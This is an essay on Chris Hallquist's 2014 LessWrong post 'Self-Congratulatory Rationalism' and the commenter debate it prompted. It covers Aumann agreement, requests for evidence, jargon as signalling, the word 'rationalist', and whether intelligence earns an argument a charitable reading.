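# Chris Hallquist's "Self-Congratulatory Rationalism" (2014) and the debate it started

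## What Hallquist's post said and how readers first answered it

Chris Hallquist posted the essay *Self-Congratulatory Rationalism* in 2014 on LessWrong, an internet forum for people who want to reason and decide better. He argued that many of the forum's members trusted their own group's rationality on weak grounds. The essay received several hundred comments.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. The forum grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement that is now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. The people around LessWrong and its related blogs, meetups and organisations call themselves the rationalist community. Asterisk's *rat traps*, a magazine essay on the community's blogs, traces them to the comments section of Overcoming Bias. By early 2014 LessWrong had local meetups, a survey of its members and a long series of founding essays by Yudkowsky,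 which members call the Sequences.

They use "rationality" for two skills: forming accurate beliefs (epistemic rationality) and reaching one's goals (instrumental rationality). The community's motto that rationality is "systematized winning" refers to the instrumental kind. Hallquist's complaint is mostly about the epistemic kind.

Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. LessWrong and MIRI drew on the same supporters. A commenter on Hallquist's post imagined winning over a friend who hated LessWrong. One good result, the commenter wrote, would be a donation to MIRI or to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Hallquist makes no argument about AI in the post.

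Hallquist belonged to the rationalist community he was criticising. He came to the subject from philosophy, which he calls his home field, and from blogging about atheism. His other LessWrong posts covered lying, fundraising for charity, and whether anyone should try to build the best possible case for creationism. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain and ran the blog Slate Star Codex, called Hallquist's output "voluminous" in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), a reply to a later essay. Hallquist had also signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, which many in the community take seriously and most outsiders find strange.

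### The thesis

Hallquist writes that he used to attribute the long-standing complaint that atheists, sceptics and rationalists congratulate themselves to an unwillingness to admit that rejecting astrology is more rational than accepting it. He changed his mind when he began to meet members of LessWrong who, as he puts it, imagined themselves "paragons of rationality" and expected other people to agree. Some thought it ridiculous that they might ever react badly to an unwelcome truth. Others declared the community superior for flimsy reasons or none. Yet the same people constantly criticised each other, which he takes as a sign that they do not rate each other's reasoning very highly.

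Hallquist starts with disagreement, drawing on Aumann's agreement theorem, a 1976 result that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Members of LessWrong do go on disagreeing, which implies that they don't consider one another ideal reasoners, and he thinks they are right. He then goes through the reasons a member might still give for trusting the group. One is high intelligence, and he answers that clever people make terrible arguments. Another is that members should read one another charitably. Someone once told him to be more charitable "because you know I'm sane", and he says he wanted to reply that he knew no such thing. He then discusses weirdness and jargon, and suggests how a group can come to feel superior without having earned it.

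The post is not entirely clear about whether Hallquist is criticising what members think of themselves or what they think of each other. Alexander noticed this and commented that deferring to clever people and reading them generously looked to him like modesty, the opposite of self-congratulation. Hallquist replied that he meant self-congratulatory attitudes towards the in-group, not towards oneself. That claim is narrower than his opening, which is about people who think *themselves* paragons, and it is easier to defend, because someone can doubt their own judgement and still assume that their friends' judgement is far better than a stranger's.

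### Weirdness and jargon

The argument about weirdness uses a theory from the psychology and sociology of religion. According to this theory, practices that look foolish, such as snake-handling and circumcision, are useful because they demand a sacrifice. Few people would make that sacrifice without being committed, so those who do show the group a loyalty that is hard to fake. This is a case of signalling, which means saying or doing something because of what it shows others about oneself.

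Hallquist extends the theory by suggesting that doctrines might work as rituals do, since a believer who professes one god in three persons, and admits to being unable to explain it, risks ridicule. Subcultures get the same effect from tattoos and odd clothes, or by finding reasons why something everyone else considers innocent is really evil. A large stock of jargon and in-jokes can do it too, because learning it all takes a newcomer time. He thinks this is probably harmless when people do it knowingly and with some humour, but he worries when a group starts to treat its oddities as proof that it is better than other groups.

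Hallquist liked some of LessWrong's jargon, but he thought "I have a poor mental model of" was a silly way to admit not understanding something very well. He was more critical of the political vocabulary. A friend had told him that LessWrong's members were more rational than other people because "they avoid blue-green politics", an allusion to the chariot-racing factions of Byzantium. It took him a day to realise that this meant partisanship. America's founders worried about partisanship in the eighteenth century, and newspaper columnists still do, so avoiding it is hardly distinctive. He argued that giving this old worry an obscure name gave members an excuse to look down on anyone with mainstream political views.

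One commenter accepted that people use jargon partly for signalling, but listed other uses. By using a shared term, a speaker shows the listener which ideas they already know. Jargon can also be more exact than ordinary language. For example, "group" and "set" are near synonyms in conversation but refer to different objects in mathematics. And it can be more vivid, as when someone refers to Hamlet instead of saying "indecisive".

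Another reader objected that "mental model" was not LessWrong jargon, since nobody there had coined it and its meaning was plain from its parts. A critic of the phrase suggested trying it on a stranger who has just given you directions, and predicted that the stranger would think you insane. Someone replied that cognitive scientists use the term, and that having a poor mental model differs from knowing nothing about a subject you have never studied, such as anthropology. On this view, someone has a poor model of religious believers if they have tried to predict how believers act and keep getting it wrong.

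That seems a fair defence of "mental model", but it does little to defend "blue-green politics", which the first objector conceded was a real example of jargon. Alexander answered the whole complaint about jargon with "Yeah, probably". He thought many of the terms were useful because they carry a slightly different meaning or recall a more formal theory, but that people could drop the jargon in many other cases without losing anything.

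Hallquist's comparison with religion is weaker than he makes it sound, mainly because jargon is a much less demanding test of loyalty. Decoding one phrase left him mildly puzzled for a day, while a snake-handler may die. But this difference doesn't affect his point about superiority, which depends on an unfamiliar word making a familiar idea look like a discovery. His friend's remark is a decent example of that, though only one.

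A commenter also objected to Hallquist's general suspicion of signalling, saying that people who are bad at signalling games will struggle to be accepted, and that these games hold a community together well enough for discussion to happen. Hallquist agreed, and said he wished he had stressed in the post that suppressing open signalling may only make it covert. He wanted people to avoid the harmful kinds.

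### The advice, and the word "rationalist"

Hallquist closes with advice he calls boring. He says that some people do reason better than others, but that it is an extraordinary claim that a real person comes anywhere near an ideal reasoner, and readers should demand evidence for it. They should also apply Robin Hanson's well-known cynicism about motives to their own group. Finally, he doubts that "rationalism" is a good name for a movement. The name "effective altruism" reminds people that the movement's purpose is to find the charitable work that does the most good, but he thinks "rationality" makes it a little too easy to forget what the skill is supposed to achieve.

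Readers also discussed the name "rationalist". One commenter had found it "quite alarming" to see members call themselves rationalists, because they used to say "aspiring rationalists", acknowledging that they had some way to go. Another pointed out that the forum's own welcome post asked newcomers how they had come to identify as rationalists. Someone edited the welcome post, then asked whether anybody knew a one-syllable word for "aspiring". Suggestions included "would-be", "budding" and "demirationalist".

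One commenter disagreed, arguing that "rationalist" had never implied perfection. A rationalist is someone in favour of rationality and need not claim to be perfectly rational, just as a theist does not claim to be God. The commenter traced this sense back at least to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in *Why I Am A Rationalist* does call himself "an unrepentant Rationalist" and a few sentences later supposes that men and women will never be completely rational. The commenter proposed keeping the word and saying "ideal rationalists" when discussing Aumann's theorem. Another commenter blamed the suffix "-ist", which can mark the follower of a doctrine, as in "Marxist", or someone who practises a skill, as in "dentist". This commenter preferred the second sense, since it is possible to be a bad dentist.

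Other writers have made the same defence elsewhere. *"Aspiring Rationalist" Considered Harmful* compares "rationalist" to "guitarist", which nobody takes as a claim to play like Jimi Hendrix. In Astral Codex Ten's *If You Can Be Bad, You Can Also Be Good*, Alexander notes that we call people kind without meaning that they are perfectly kind, and complains that critics insist on perfection only when someone aims at objectivity.

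They are probably right about what the word means, but Hallquist's worry was that the name "rationalist" leaves out the goal, not that it implies perfection. Adding "aspiring" does not supply the goal. A commenter who thought the name was "terrible branding" raised the same problem, asking what the community is trying to win at if rationality is winning.

### Who, specifically?

The most awkward question for Hallquist came from a commenter who quoted the line about paragons of rationality and asked, "who specifically?" The commenter did not recognise the description, but understood why Hallquist might not want to single people out and invited examples by private message. Another reader asked when anyone had ever said that clever people must not be dismissed, and could recall only someone defending religion saying so. Hallquist's post gives no names or links for either claim. Its evidence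 is a few remembered conversations, which may be accurate but cannot show how common the attitude was.

The comments supply some of the evidence that the post lacks. The person who asked for names also said that they were much better than the average person at hearing unpleasant opinions without "freaking out", and that such people were more common on LessWrong than in the general population. They saw nothing wrong in saying so if it was true. Another commenter agreed with Hallquist about overconfidence, and blamed members who imitated high-status figures speaking with great confidence about things they were only 70% sure of. But this commenter also argued that even one of LessWrong's least rational members might do well to sound more confident than an outsider, because many confident outsiders are even less rational. None of the commenters offered a measurement, and a few comments cannot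 establish a trend, but they do show that the attitude existed and that some members would defend it.

Others thought he was repeating old lessons. One commenter said the concerns "aren't really news here" because Yudkowsky had warned years earlier that knowing about biases can hurt people, and the Sequences treat the clever arguer as someone to avoid becoming. The commenter still thought the reminder was worth having. Another reader said the Sequences had left them less sure of their own sanity. Hallquist could accept all of this, since people may not heed the warnings. He says in the post that he had thought the difference between intelligence and rationality was a founding premise of LessWrong, so he was surprised to hear members talk as if it were not.

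The sharpest criticism came from a reader who largely agreed with Hallquist. This commenter often wanted to shout at the screen, "stop coming up with clever arguments and pay attention to reality!", and suspected that members cared more about seeming clever than about being right. When someone replied that most people there were honestly trying, the commenter admitted being too cynical but said that, on the "outside view", LessWrong still looked built for cleverness. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out. The term comes from research on how badly people estimate the time a task will take. The next several replies were about whether the commenter had used it correctly. The commenter wrote a parody of the exchange while it was still going on, and eventually conceded that "an objective point of view" would have worked. By then the other person had called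 the question of LessWrong's rationality boring. The exchange illustrates the trouble with jargon better than anything in the post, although the objection to how the commenter used the term was sound.

### "Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls"

Complaints like Hallquist's kept coming, mostly from outside the community, and in 2017 Alexander wrote a general answer to them, *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. He compares critics of rationalists to people who have read no economics and announce that economists think everyone is perfectly rational. He argues that such critics accuse rationalists of never having considered the problems that rationalists worry about most. He grants that past attempts to remake the world by reason, the skulls of the title, ended badly, but says the community has studied them. Its members keep public lists of their mistakes, they have tried to get people to say "aspiring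 rationalist", and about a fifth of those over 30 in the latest survey had doctorates. He adds that they are surely still making terrible mistakes, but says these are new ones.

The first commenter, Ashley Yakeley, accused Alexander of inventing the critic he was refuting. Alexander replied that the community did receive this kind of criticism, and linked to a debate then taking place on social media. The essay answers those critics well.

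Hallquist, by contrast, knew the Sequences and quoted the forum's wiki. He said that some members ranked their own circle above other people without good evidence, but he never suggested that they had not thought about bias. One of Alexander's commenters distinguished what rationalists do from what they "have discussed and are aware of". Most of Alexander's essay concerns awareness. The public lists of mistakes are an exception, since keeping one is a habit that ought to make a person humbler. The doctorates show that members have credentials, which Hallquist would not have disputed.

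The argument also risks giving the community one more reason to think well of itself, because it can take comfort in having noticed the skulls. Alexander hopes only that constant vigilance has given the community "at least a tiny bit of a leg up" in finding out what is true. He offers no measurement of this, and in the 2014 thread he had reported that LessWrong's survey found its members badly overconfident. In 2019 he told Slate Star Codex readers that he doubted people could use rationality even to sort through self-help books and reliably turn the good advice into a practical advantage. He wrote that readers who wanted bigger claims should start with the Center for Applied Rationality, LessWrong and "various AI safety stuff".

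## Does disagreement show that people distrust each other's reasoning?

Hallquist's first argument rests on the agreement theorem. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people will assign the same probability to a claim if three conditions hold. First, they have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had any private information. Second, each updates those probabilities correctly on whatever they learn. Third, their resulting probabilities for the claim, called posteriors, are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

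Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on LessWrong, explained the proof in a 2009 post, *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*. The proof starts with a list of every way the world might be. What Alice has seen rules out some of these possible worlds, and what Bob has seen rules out others. The proof then uses the set of worlds that remains after allowing for everything Alice thinks Bob might have seen, everything Bob might then think Alice has seen, and so on. If it is common knowledge that Alice says 70%, then she would say 70% whatever she had seen within that set. Someone who knew only that the real world was somewhere in the set would therefore also say 70%, since their answer is an average of the answers Alice might give, and those are all 70%. By the same reasoning, that person would also give Bob's figure. But a person with one prior and one body of information can have only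 one answer, so Alice's and Bob's figures must match.

The economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) applied this result to everyday arguments in *Are Disagreements Honest?*. They call a disagreement honest when the people involved respect each other's relevant abilities and take each stated opinion to be the speaker's best estimate of the truth, given that person's information and effort. In their example, John and Mary hear a noise and look out of different windows at the same car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes that John is honest and would think what she thinks if he had seen what she saw, she has no reason to give her own glimpse extra weight just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, both should give her glimpse extra weight. They can keep trading estimates until they agree.

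John and Mary don't have to be perfect for this to work. Cowen and Hanson cite later results in which people are only fairly sure of each other's opinions, or can only roughly imitate an ideal reasoner. If John thinks there is a small chance that Mary is lying or has misheard him, that justifies only a small difference between their estimates.

The common prior matters much more, because people who start from different priors can disagree forever without making a mistake. Cowen and Hanson doubt that this justifies most real disagreements. They point out that DNA can't encode an opinion on every topic, but it might encode a belief that you reason better than other people. That belief, combined with chance differences in how people first encounter a subject, could produce endless disagreements. People object to such self-flattery when they see it in others. One survey found that almost half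 of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break the standards they hold others to, usually by deceiving themselves rather than by lying.

### From disagreement to distrust

This paper is the source of Hallquist's claim that members of LessWrong "don't think all that highly of each other's rationality". He noted in *Self-Congratulatory Rationalism* that when they criticise each other, they often don't expect to agree soon, and that even experienced members sometimes knowingly disagree for a long time.

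Hallquist then applied the argument to requests for evidence. Cowen and Hanson write that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If so, a listener who trusts the speaker's reasoning needs only the opinion. He concluded that asking "what's the evidence for that?" implies that you don't trust the speaker's rationality enough to take their word for it. He thought this distrust was nearly always the right attitude to real people. But he found it odd that the LessWrong Wiki said members could probably only approximate Aumann's kind of agreement through "careful deliberative discourse", when the theorem is about people who don't need to deliberate.

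Hallquist compares disagreeing with someone to Moore's paradox, a puzzle about the sentence "it's raining, but I don't believe it's raining". The sentence could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Similarly, he says, you cannot hold an opinion while considering it less rational than its rivals, because you would then change your mind. So you seem forced to think that your own opinions are rational and other people's are not.

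He thinks the preface paradox justifies some humility. An author can believe every sentence in a book and still write in the preface that the book must contain errors. If a book makes 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. Likewise, you can think each of your beliefs is rational and still expect some of them not to be.

The second comparison works better than the first. Moore's paradox explains why I must think you are mistaken, but mistaken people are often rational. You may not have seen the evidence I have. The preface paradox doesn't help in an actual argument because it doesn't show which belief is false.

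### Why a trusting listener might still ask

In a comment on Hallquist's post, Dai said that he didn't trust Hallquist's rationality either, but that he had another reason for asking for evidence. Even if a speaker were fully rational, Dai could not work out from the speaker's probability alone what evidence the speaker must have seen.

Suppose Alice and Bob both start at 50% on some claim. After each looks into it, Alice reports 67% and Bob reports 90%. In odds, Alice's evidence favours the claim by 2 to 1 and Bob's by 9 to 1. If they found different pieces of evidence, and these are independent of each other whether the claim is true or false, the odds multiply to 18 to 1 and both should now be about 95% confident. But Bob may already have seen everything Alice saw. His 9 to 1 then includes her 2 to 1, and the right answer is 90%. Alice and Bob report the same numbers in both cases, so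 anyone who wants the right answer has to find out what evidence each of them used.

The example also shows that reaching agreement doesn't mean averaging the two estimates. The average of the two reports is about 78%, which is worse than Bob's original estimate in both cases. When a commenter suggested that people should always move towards the other person's position, someone replied that two people who both lean towards a claim may each become more confident than either was before.

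A case with two coins shows this more clearly. Alice sees the result of one fair coin toss, Bob sees the result of another, and both are asked whether the coins match. Alice sees heads, but Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says 50%. Bob says 50% for the same reason. They agree immediately and their estimates are common knowledge, but they would learn nothing by repeating them. If Alice said "heads" and Bob said "tails", they would know the answer. They trust each other completely and don't disagree, yet each still has a good reason to ask what the other saw.

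Another commenter described how this can happen in a meeting. Everyone prefers policy X to policy Y, and each person tells the chair that X has an 80% chance of success, so the group adopts it. But each person had a different worry about X, and they would have chosen Y if they had shared their worries. If five people each see a different, independent flaw with a 20% chance of making X fail, X has only about a 33% chance of success.

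### Trading estimates instead

Hallquist replied that two people trading estimates should not need to deduce exactly what the other has observed. If Alice tells Bob her estimate and he barely changes his, she can infer that he thinks he has good evidence. She may at first think she is better informed. But if he still hasn't changed his estimate after several rounds, she should start to doubt this, and Bob should start to doubt that he is better informed than she is. Eventually their estimates should converge. If they never do, at least one of them must doubt the other's rationality.

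This reply is better than Dai's supporters allowed. In the example above, suppose Bob knows whether Alice's evidence was new to him. After hearing her say 67%, he will announce 95% if it was and repeat 90% if it was not, so Alice can tell from his second announcement which case they are in. But if neither of them knows how much their evidence overlaps, the best they can do is settle somewhere between 90% and 95%, although they could have found the exact figure by asking one question. In the coin case, further rounds are useless. Hallquist's procedure leads to agreement, but it doesn't guarantee that the two people find out everything they could know together.

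Dai blurred this distinction too. He wrote in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* that people who reach agreement by exchanging probabilities essentially still have to communicate all their information. The coin case and a theorem by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson both show that they don't. A commenter cited the theorem against Dai in 2014, as someone had under his original post.

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), Aaronson asked how long two ideal reasoners with a common prior would have to talk to reach agreement. He found that the number of bits they must exchange to agree closely, with high probability, depends on how close they want to get, not on how much they know. He had expected the conversation to be absurdly long, which would have explained why honest people disagree. If ε is the gap they will tolerate, the number of bits grows roughly as 1/ε², so narrowing the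 gap from ten percentage points to one multiplies it by about a hundred.

Such a short conversation is possible because the two people only have to agree with each other. Aaronson says his measure of communication doesn't depend on whether their estimates match reality. His result therefore doesn't make asking for evidence pointless.

Dai also doubted that the result applied to human beings, and he seems to be right. Aaronson's procedure for reasoners with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε⁶. For a gap ε of ten percentage points, 1/ε⁶ is already a million. Aaronson called the procedure "still not practical", though he expected improvements. Dai suggested that people tell each other what they know, since he knew of no other practical way for two humans to reach agreement reliably. Someone replied that there was no practical way, "full stop", and that exchanging all the evidence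 would not be reliable either.

### Referees and forecasters

One commenter called the idea that opinions can replace evidence one of the "loonier" ones to come out of Overcoming Bias, and offered a counterexample from experience of choosing papers for academic conferences. Several referees read each paper, rate it from definite accept to definite reject, and explain why. The committee accepts a paper without discussion if all the referees love it, and rejects it if they all firmly reject it. But sometimes three referees say definite accept and one says definite reject. The dissenter may be the only one who has misunderstood the paper, or the only one who knows that another conference has just accepted almost the same paper. The committee has to read the referees' reasons because the same ratings can call for opposite decisions.

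Other commenters objected that Hanson had surely thought of this, and that the committee could show the referees each other's ratings and ask them to vote again. This is the idea behind the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise over several rounds. The writer gwern pointed out that many Delphi panels had shared only statistics and still done well. Prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, also produce accurate forecasts, even though traders see prices and not each other's evidence.

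But the review of Delphi research that gwern quoted, by Gene Rowe and George Wright, found that panels did better when members saw reasons as well as statistics. It recommended giving members the average estimate and every panellist's rationale. When the critic pointed this out, gwern agreed that more information is often better but said the question had been whether sharing summaries works at all.

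Gwern was right that summaries can work very well, especially when many people are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, and "loony" was unfair. But Hallquist's claim needed more than this. If asking for reasons is a sign of distrust, then reasons should add nothing for people who trust each other. The referee who knows about the duplicate paper is a counterexample, because the other three could trust that referee's judgement completely and still not know whether the referee had noticed a duplicate or had merely disliked the paper more than they did.

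### What Alexander wanted from an argument

Scott Alexander wrote that if everyone on LessWrong recorded a probability that Russia would invade Ukraine the next day, he would happily trust the average over his own judgement. He called this "Aumann-adjusting", although a simple average is not what Aumann's theorem requires. He was willing to settle disagreements with many of the forum's members this way, but he wanted to discuss them first.

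Alexander's main reason was that people who talk come to understand the subject better. They may also find that the question was too crude. If one person says California is hot and another says it is cold, they could settle on 50%, but it would be more useful to ask which parts are hot at which times of year. In other cases, the argument turns out to be about values. An opponent of capital punishment may know that many people on death row are innocent, which a supporter should take into account, or may simply think that killing is always wrong. Alexander also suspected that many arguments between liberals and conservatives come from drawing the boundaries of categories in different places and then reasoning correctly from them. People have to discover such a difference through discussion before they can adjust for it. He thought that much of this would look like disrespect from the outside.

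This explains well why members of LessWrong argue so much, but less fully why they don't stop. Hallquist accepted that a discussion which looked disrespectful could end in agreement, but replied that many of the community's disagreements had lasted, including Yudkowsky's with Hanson and some within MIRI. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if he and another member, Alicorn, still disagreed about the ethics of white lies after a thorough discussion, though he wasn't sure. Alexander asked whether the theorem covers ethics at all. Cowen and Hanson say that it can, if the people arguing believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. People who don't believe this can say that the theorem doesn't cover their moral disagreements, but they can't say the same of their disputes about facts.

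### What lasting disagreement does show

Dai listed three reasons why people trying to be rational might fail to agree: they have different priors, they take different shortcuts or make different errors in their reasoning, or they have not finished exchanging information. The last reason involves no distrust, and Dai thought it could keep two honest people disagreeing indefinitely, because they might have too much to tell each other. But a commenter on his post pointed out that if the evidence is too complicated to share, each person should admit to being unsure, and neither should be confident of being the one who is right. Dai said this made a lot of sense to him, and guessed that people might not behave this way because nobody had told them to.

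Ideal reasoners would also be unable to predict how each other's next estimate would differ from their own. Aaronson imagines Bob giving a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replying with 90%. Most people in her place would expect Bob to go up to perhaps 10% or 15%, out of politeness. If they were ideal reasoners with a common prior, her best guess of his next estimate would be 90%, because her reply would already have taken his 5% into account. If she can confidently predict that he will stay far below her, they are not ideal reasoners with a common prior. In *On Disagreement, Again*, Hanson notes that the result requires people to listen to each other and take what they hear seriously, which is more or less what Hallquist thinks they fail to do.

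Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, later drew a similar conclusion in *disagreement comes from the dark world*. Two people at a bus stop may have different ideas of when the bus will come, but if one says "six minutes; I just checked the schedule", the other accepts this and neither notices that they disagreed. When a disagreement lasts, Davis infers that at least one person is behaving as if they had some goal other than the truth, though this may only be bias. A commenter replied that Aumann's theorem shows that ideal reasoners end up agreeing, but not that they can get there efficiently. This is a fair objection to treating every stubborn argument as a moral failing, but it doesn't explain as well why people who cannot do the calculation are so often sure of the result.

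So Hallquist was wrong about requests for evidence, because people have good reason to ask for evidence even from someone they trust completely. He had a stronger case about factual disagreements that persist after both people have listened, and whose course each can predict. If Alice and Bob still assign a claim probabilities of 90% and 5% after a long discussion, and they did not start from very different priors, at least one of them probably has serious doubts about the other's reasoning.

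Even then, doubting someone's reasoning on one question, compared with one's own, is much weaker than not thinking highly of them. A doctor can reject a colleague's diagnosis and still send her own children to that colleague. A member of LessWrong can likewise argue with the other members every day and still consider them far better reasoners than the general public. Their constant arguments are therefore poor evidence that they don't really believe in the group's superiority, and they give no sign of whether that belief is justified.

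## Should intelligence or group membership earn an argument a charitable reading?

People had told Hallquist never to be dismissive of what smart people say, and had suggested that LessWrong's high average IQ meant its members didn't make bad arguments. He thought they made bad arguments all the time.

In *Self-Congratulatory Rationalism*, Hallquist suggests that intelligence can even make arguments worse, because difficult arguments are a way to show off. Alexander wrote in an earlier LessWrong post that fairly intelligent people hold opinions that are hard to understand, while very intelligent people hold plain ones to show they have nothing to prove. Hallquist accepts this but points out that the very rich also buy things the moderately rich can't afford. Similarly, a very intelligent person may defend a position that other intelligent people struggle to follow, or invent a complicated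 justification for an opinion usually found among the uneducated.

Hallquist thought philosophy was especially prone to this. Philosophers never agree on whether someone has solved a problem, so the profession can't reward people for being right, only for being impressive. Philosophers' scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, suggest they are among the cleverest academics. Yet members of LessWrong were known for dismissing mainstream philosophy, and Hallquist thought they were largely right. Anyone who agrees with them can't also believe that a high IQ protects people from bad arguments.

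### Plantinga's argument and the flying pigs

Hallquist's main example is the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's modal ontological argument for the existence of God. Modal logic deals with what is possible and what is necessary. Philosophers often explain it using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A claim is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. Plantinga's argument relies on a system called S5, in which all possible worlds agree about what is necessary. It goes like this:

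1. God, by definition, is a being who exists necessarily.
2. It is possible that God exists. So in at least one possible world, it is true that God exists necessarily.
3. Whatever is necessary in one world is necessary in all of them. So God exists in every possible world.
4. Our world is one of these, so God exists.

When a commenter asked what this had to do with pigs, Hallquist replied with a version of the argument about them. It starts from the premise that "pigs fly" is possibly a necessary truth. That makes it a necessary truth in some possible world, and so true in every world, including ours. He did the same with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Mathematical truths are necessary, so if the conjecture is possibly true, it is true. The argument also works in reverse. If it is possible that God doesn't exist, then some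 possible world has no God, and since this God must exist in all worlds or none, he exists in none.

The steps are valid every time, so the problem must be in the premise. For the argument to work, "It is possible that God exists" has to mean that God exists necessarily in some possible world, and anyone who grants that has already granted the conclusion. Many atheists would grant the sentence in a different sense, because it sounds like a modest admission of ignorance. The premise about pigs also sounds harmless, but we know it is false because we know that pigs don't fly.

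Hallquist says that only "serious motivated reasoning" could lead someone to such an argument. This is harsher than his own standard of fair and accurate reading allows. In *The Nature of Necessity*, the book Hallquist recommends to his readers, Plantinga grants that the argument doesn't prove God exists. He claims only that it is reasonable to accept the premise, and therefore the conclusion. The argument about flying pigs doesn't refute this, since nobody has any reason to accept its premise. The reversed argument is a better objection because its premise looks just as reasonable as Plantinga's. Still, Plantinga's argument serves Hallquist's purpose, because a very able person made it even though it is hard to understand and gives almost no support to its conclusion.

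### Charity for people like us

Hallquist describes the principle of charity as the rule that you should read people's arguments assuming they aren't saying anything stupid. He objects that people often do say stupid things. He prefers fair and accurate reading, in which you needn't pretend a stupid argument is good but must never attribute to people stupid things they didn't say. He admits that charity prevents some flame wars.

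Hallquist was more annoyed by selective charity. People generously read writers they sympathised with, but failed to show basic fairness to writers they wanted to attack. Some openly defended this by saying the favoured writers were obviously intelligent and rational, like the member who wanted a kinder reading because Hallquist knew him to be sane. Hallquist replies that any merits charity has can't depend on how intelligent or rational the speaker is.

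Alexander agreed that clever people can be stupidly wrong, and that IQ is a "very very lossy" measure of someone's ability to be right. But he thought people could err either by trusting IQ when their own judgement tells them something is wrong, or by trusting their own judgement when smarter people disagree. A creationist who doesn't care what "really fancy scientists" think is making the second mistake. Warning people about either mistake makes the other more likely, so it matters which is more common. Studies nearly always find that people are overconfident, so Alexander would rather warn them against trusting themselves. He described what looked like a fetish for IQ as a desperate search for anything to rely on "other than our own subjective feelings of certainty".

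He made the same argument about charity. People often told him he was too charitable, yet he kept finding that he had misread someone and missed a strong argument. He thought telling people to be less charitable to smart, well-educated opponents was like telling them to eat more and exercise less, which is good advice for a few people and bad advice for most. This is why he thought Hallquist was attacking modesty.

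His best example was about Alzheimer's disease. If he read on a website written in capital letters that a bacterium causes Alzheimer's, he would dismiss the claim immediately. But when a friend with no medical training, whom he knew to be smart and reasonable, said the same thing, he looked it up and found a small but respectable group of scientists investigating whether an immune response to a bacterium triggers the disease. He still thought the idea was unlikely to be true, but he was glad to have learned that it wasn't a crackpot one.

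Alexander took the same view outside the thread. That April he wrote in Slate Star Codex's *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014) that he cringes when people go on about the stupidity of creationists and moon-hoaxers, because it lets them treat irrationality as other people's problem. But his rule of deferring to people at least as smart as you has an exception for the less smart, and in the thread his answer to "what about creationism?" was that creationists are stupid. That exception is open to the same abuse, because someone who underestimates their opponents' intelligence can follow the rule and never defer to them.

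### Whose tests are better?

Hallquist conceded that people are probably not too charitable in practice. He said he objected to charity that favours the in-group, which Alexander seemed to endorse, and he called treating membership of the rationalist community as a strong reason for charity "self-congratulatory nonsense". He also doubted that education helped much, pointing out that better-educated Republicans were more likely than other Republicans to deny global warming, partly because they had a better idea of what they were supposed to believe.

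Alexander asked what he should use instead. Most people who look like crackpots are crackpots, nobody has time to study them all, and a few turn out to be worth hearing. He thought that until somebody produced a proper test of rationality, belonging to a community that studies it was one of the few available signs of it, though he admitted it was a terrible one.

Hallquist said he looked at a person's track record of saying reasonable things and at how academics regarded the person and their ideas. He also watched for signs of a crackpot, such as a non-expert calling the mainstream view obviously stupid, or someone complaining about suppression rather than arguing their case.

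Alexander found problems with all of these. A creationist who judges Richard Dawkins by his track record will think Dawkins is wrong about God and the age of the Earth, and so will never listen to him about evolution. Alexander considered academic standing a very good guide, and would start by believing whatever mainstream academics believe. But Hallquist himself rejected much of mainstream philosophy, so he needed a way to decide which critics of the mainstream to hear. People easily spot the warning signs in their opponents but miss them in their friends, and Plantinga shows none of them.

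Alexander then explained that he rarely knew anyone's IQ. He judged people's intelligence by whether they made statements with proper logical form and good arguments, whether or not he agreed with them. Hallquist answered that proper form is easy to achieve, because anyone can add the premise "if everything I've said so far is true, then my conclusion is true". He also said that judging people by their good arguments was circular. If he thinks someone's arguments are terrible and Alexander tells him to read them more charitably, it doesn't help to add that the person has a record of making good ones.

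Hallquist wins this exchange, though the reasoning isn't completely circular. You can judge someone's arguments on a subject you know well and use the result when they write about one you don't. But that means relying on a track record, which Alexander had just called too subjective. Predictions would avoid both the circularity and the subjectivity, because a forecast turns out right or wrong whatever the reader thinks of the forecaster. One commenter already looked for people's accounts on PredictionBook, a site for recording forecasts, and assumed that anyone without one was as overconfident as ordinary people are.

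### The ulcer bacterium

Alexander's most vivid case against the warning signs was Barry Marshall, the Australian doctor who shared a Nobel Prize for showing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Marshall was right, but he would have scored badly on any checklist for crackpots. In Alexander's telling, nobody listened to Marshall or would fund a study, so he drank the bacteria and became very sick. His results appeared in a tabloid before they reached the medical journals. He believed that the establishment was ignoring him and that his discovery would transform treatment.

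A commenter replied that the story exaggerates how far scientists rejected the theory, and that some of Marshall's own statements don't match the facts. The published history supports at least part of this. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, dates the first report of the new bacteria, by Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren, to 1983. They had found the bacteria in people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, and moved on to ulcers soon afterwards. Doctors also had some good reasons for doubt. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* points out that they had data suggesting that too much acid caused ulcers. Most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer, which made the link harder to see.

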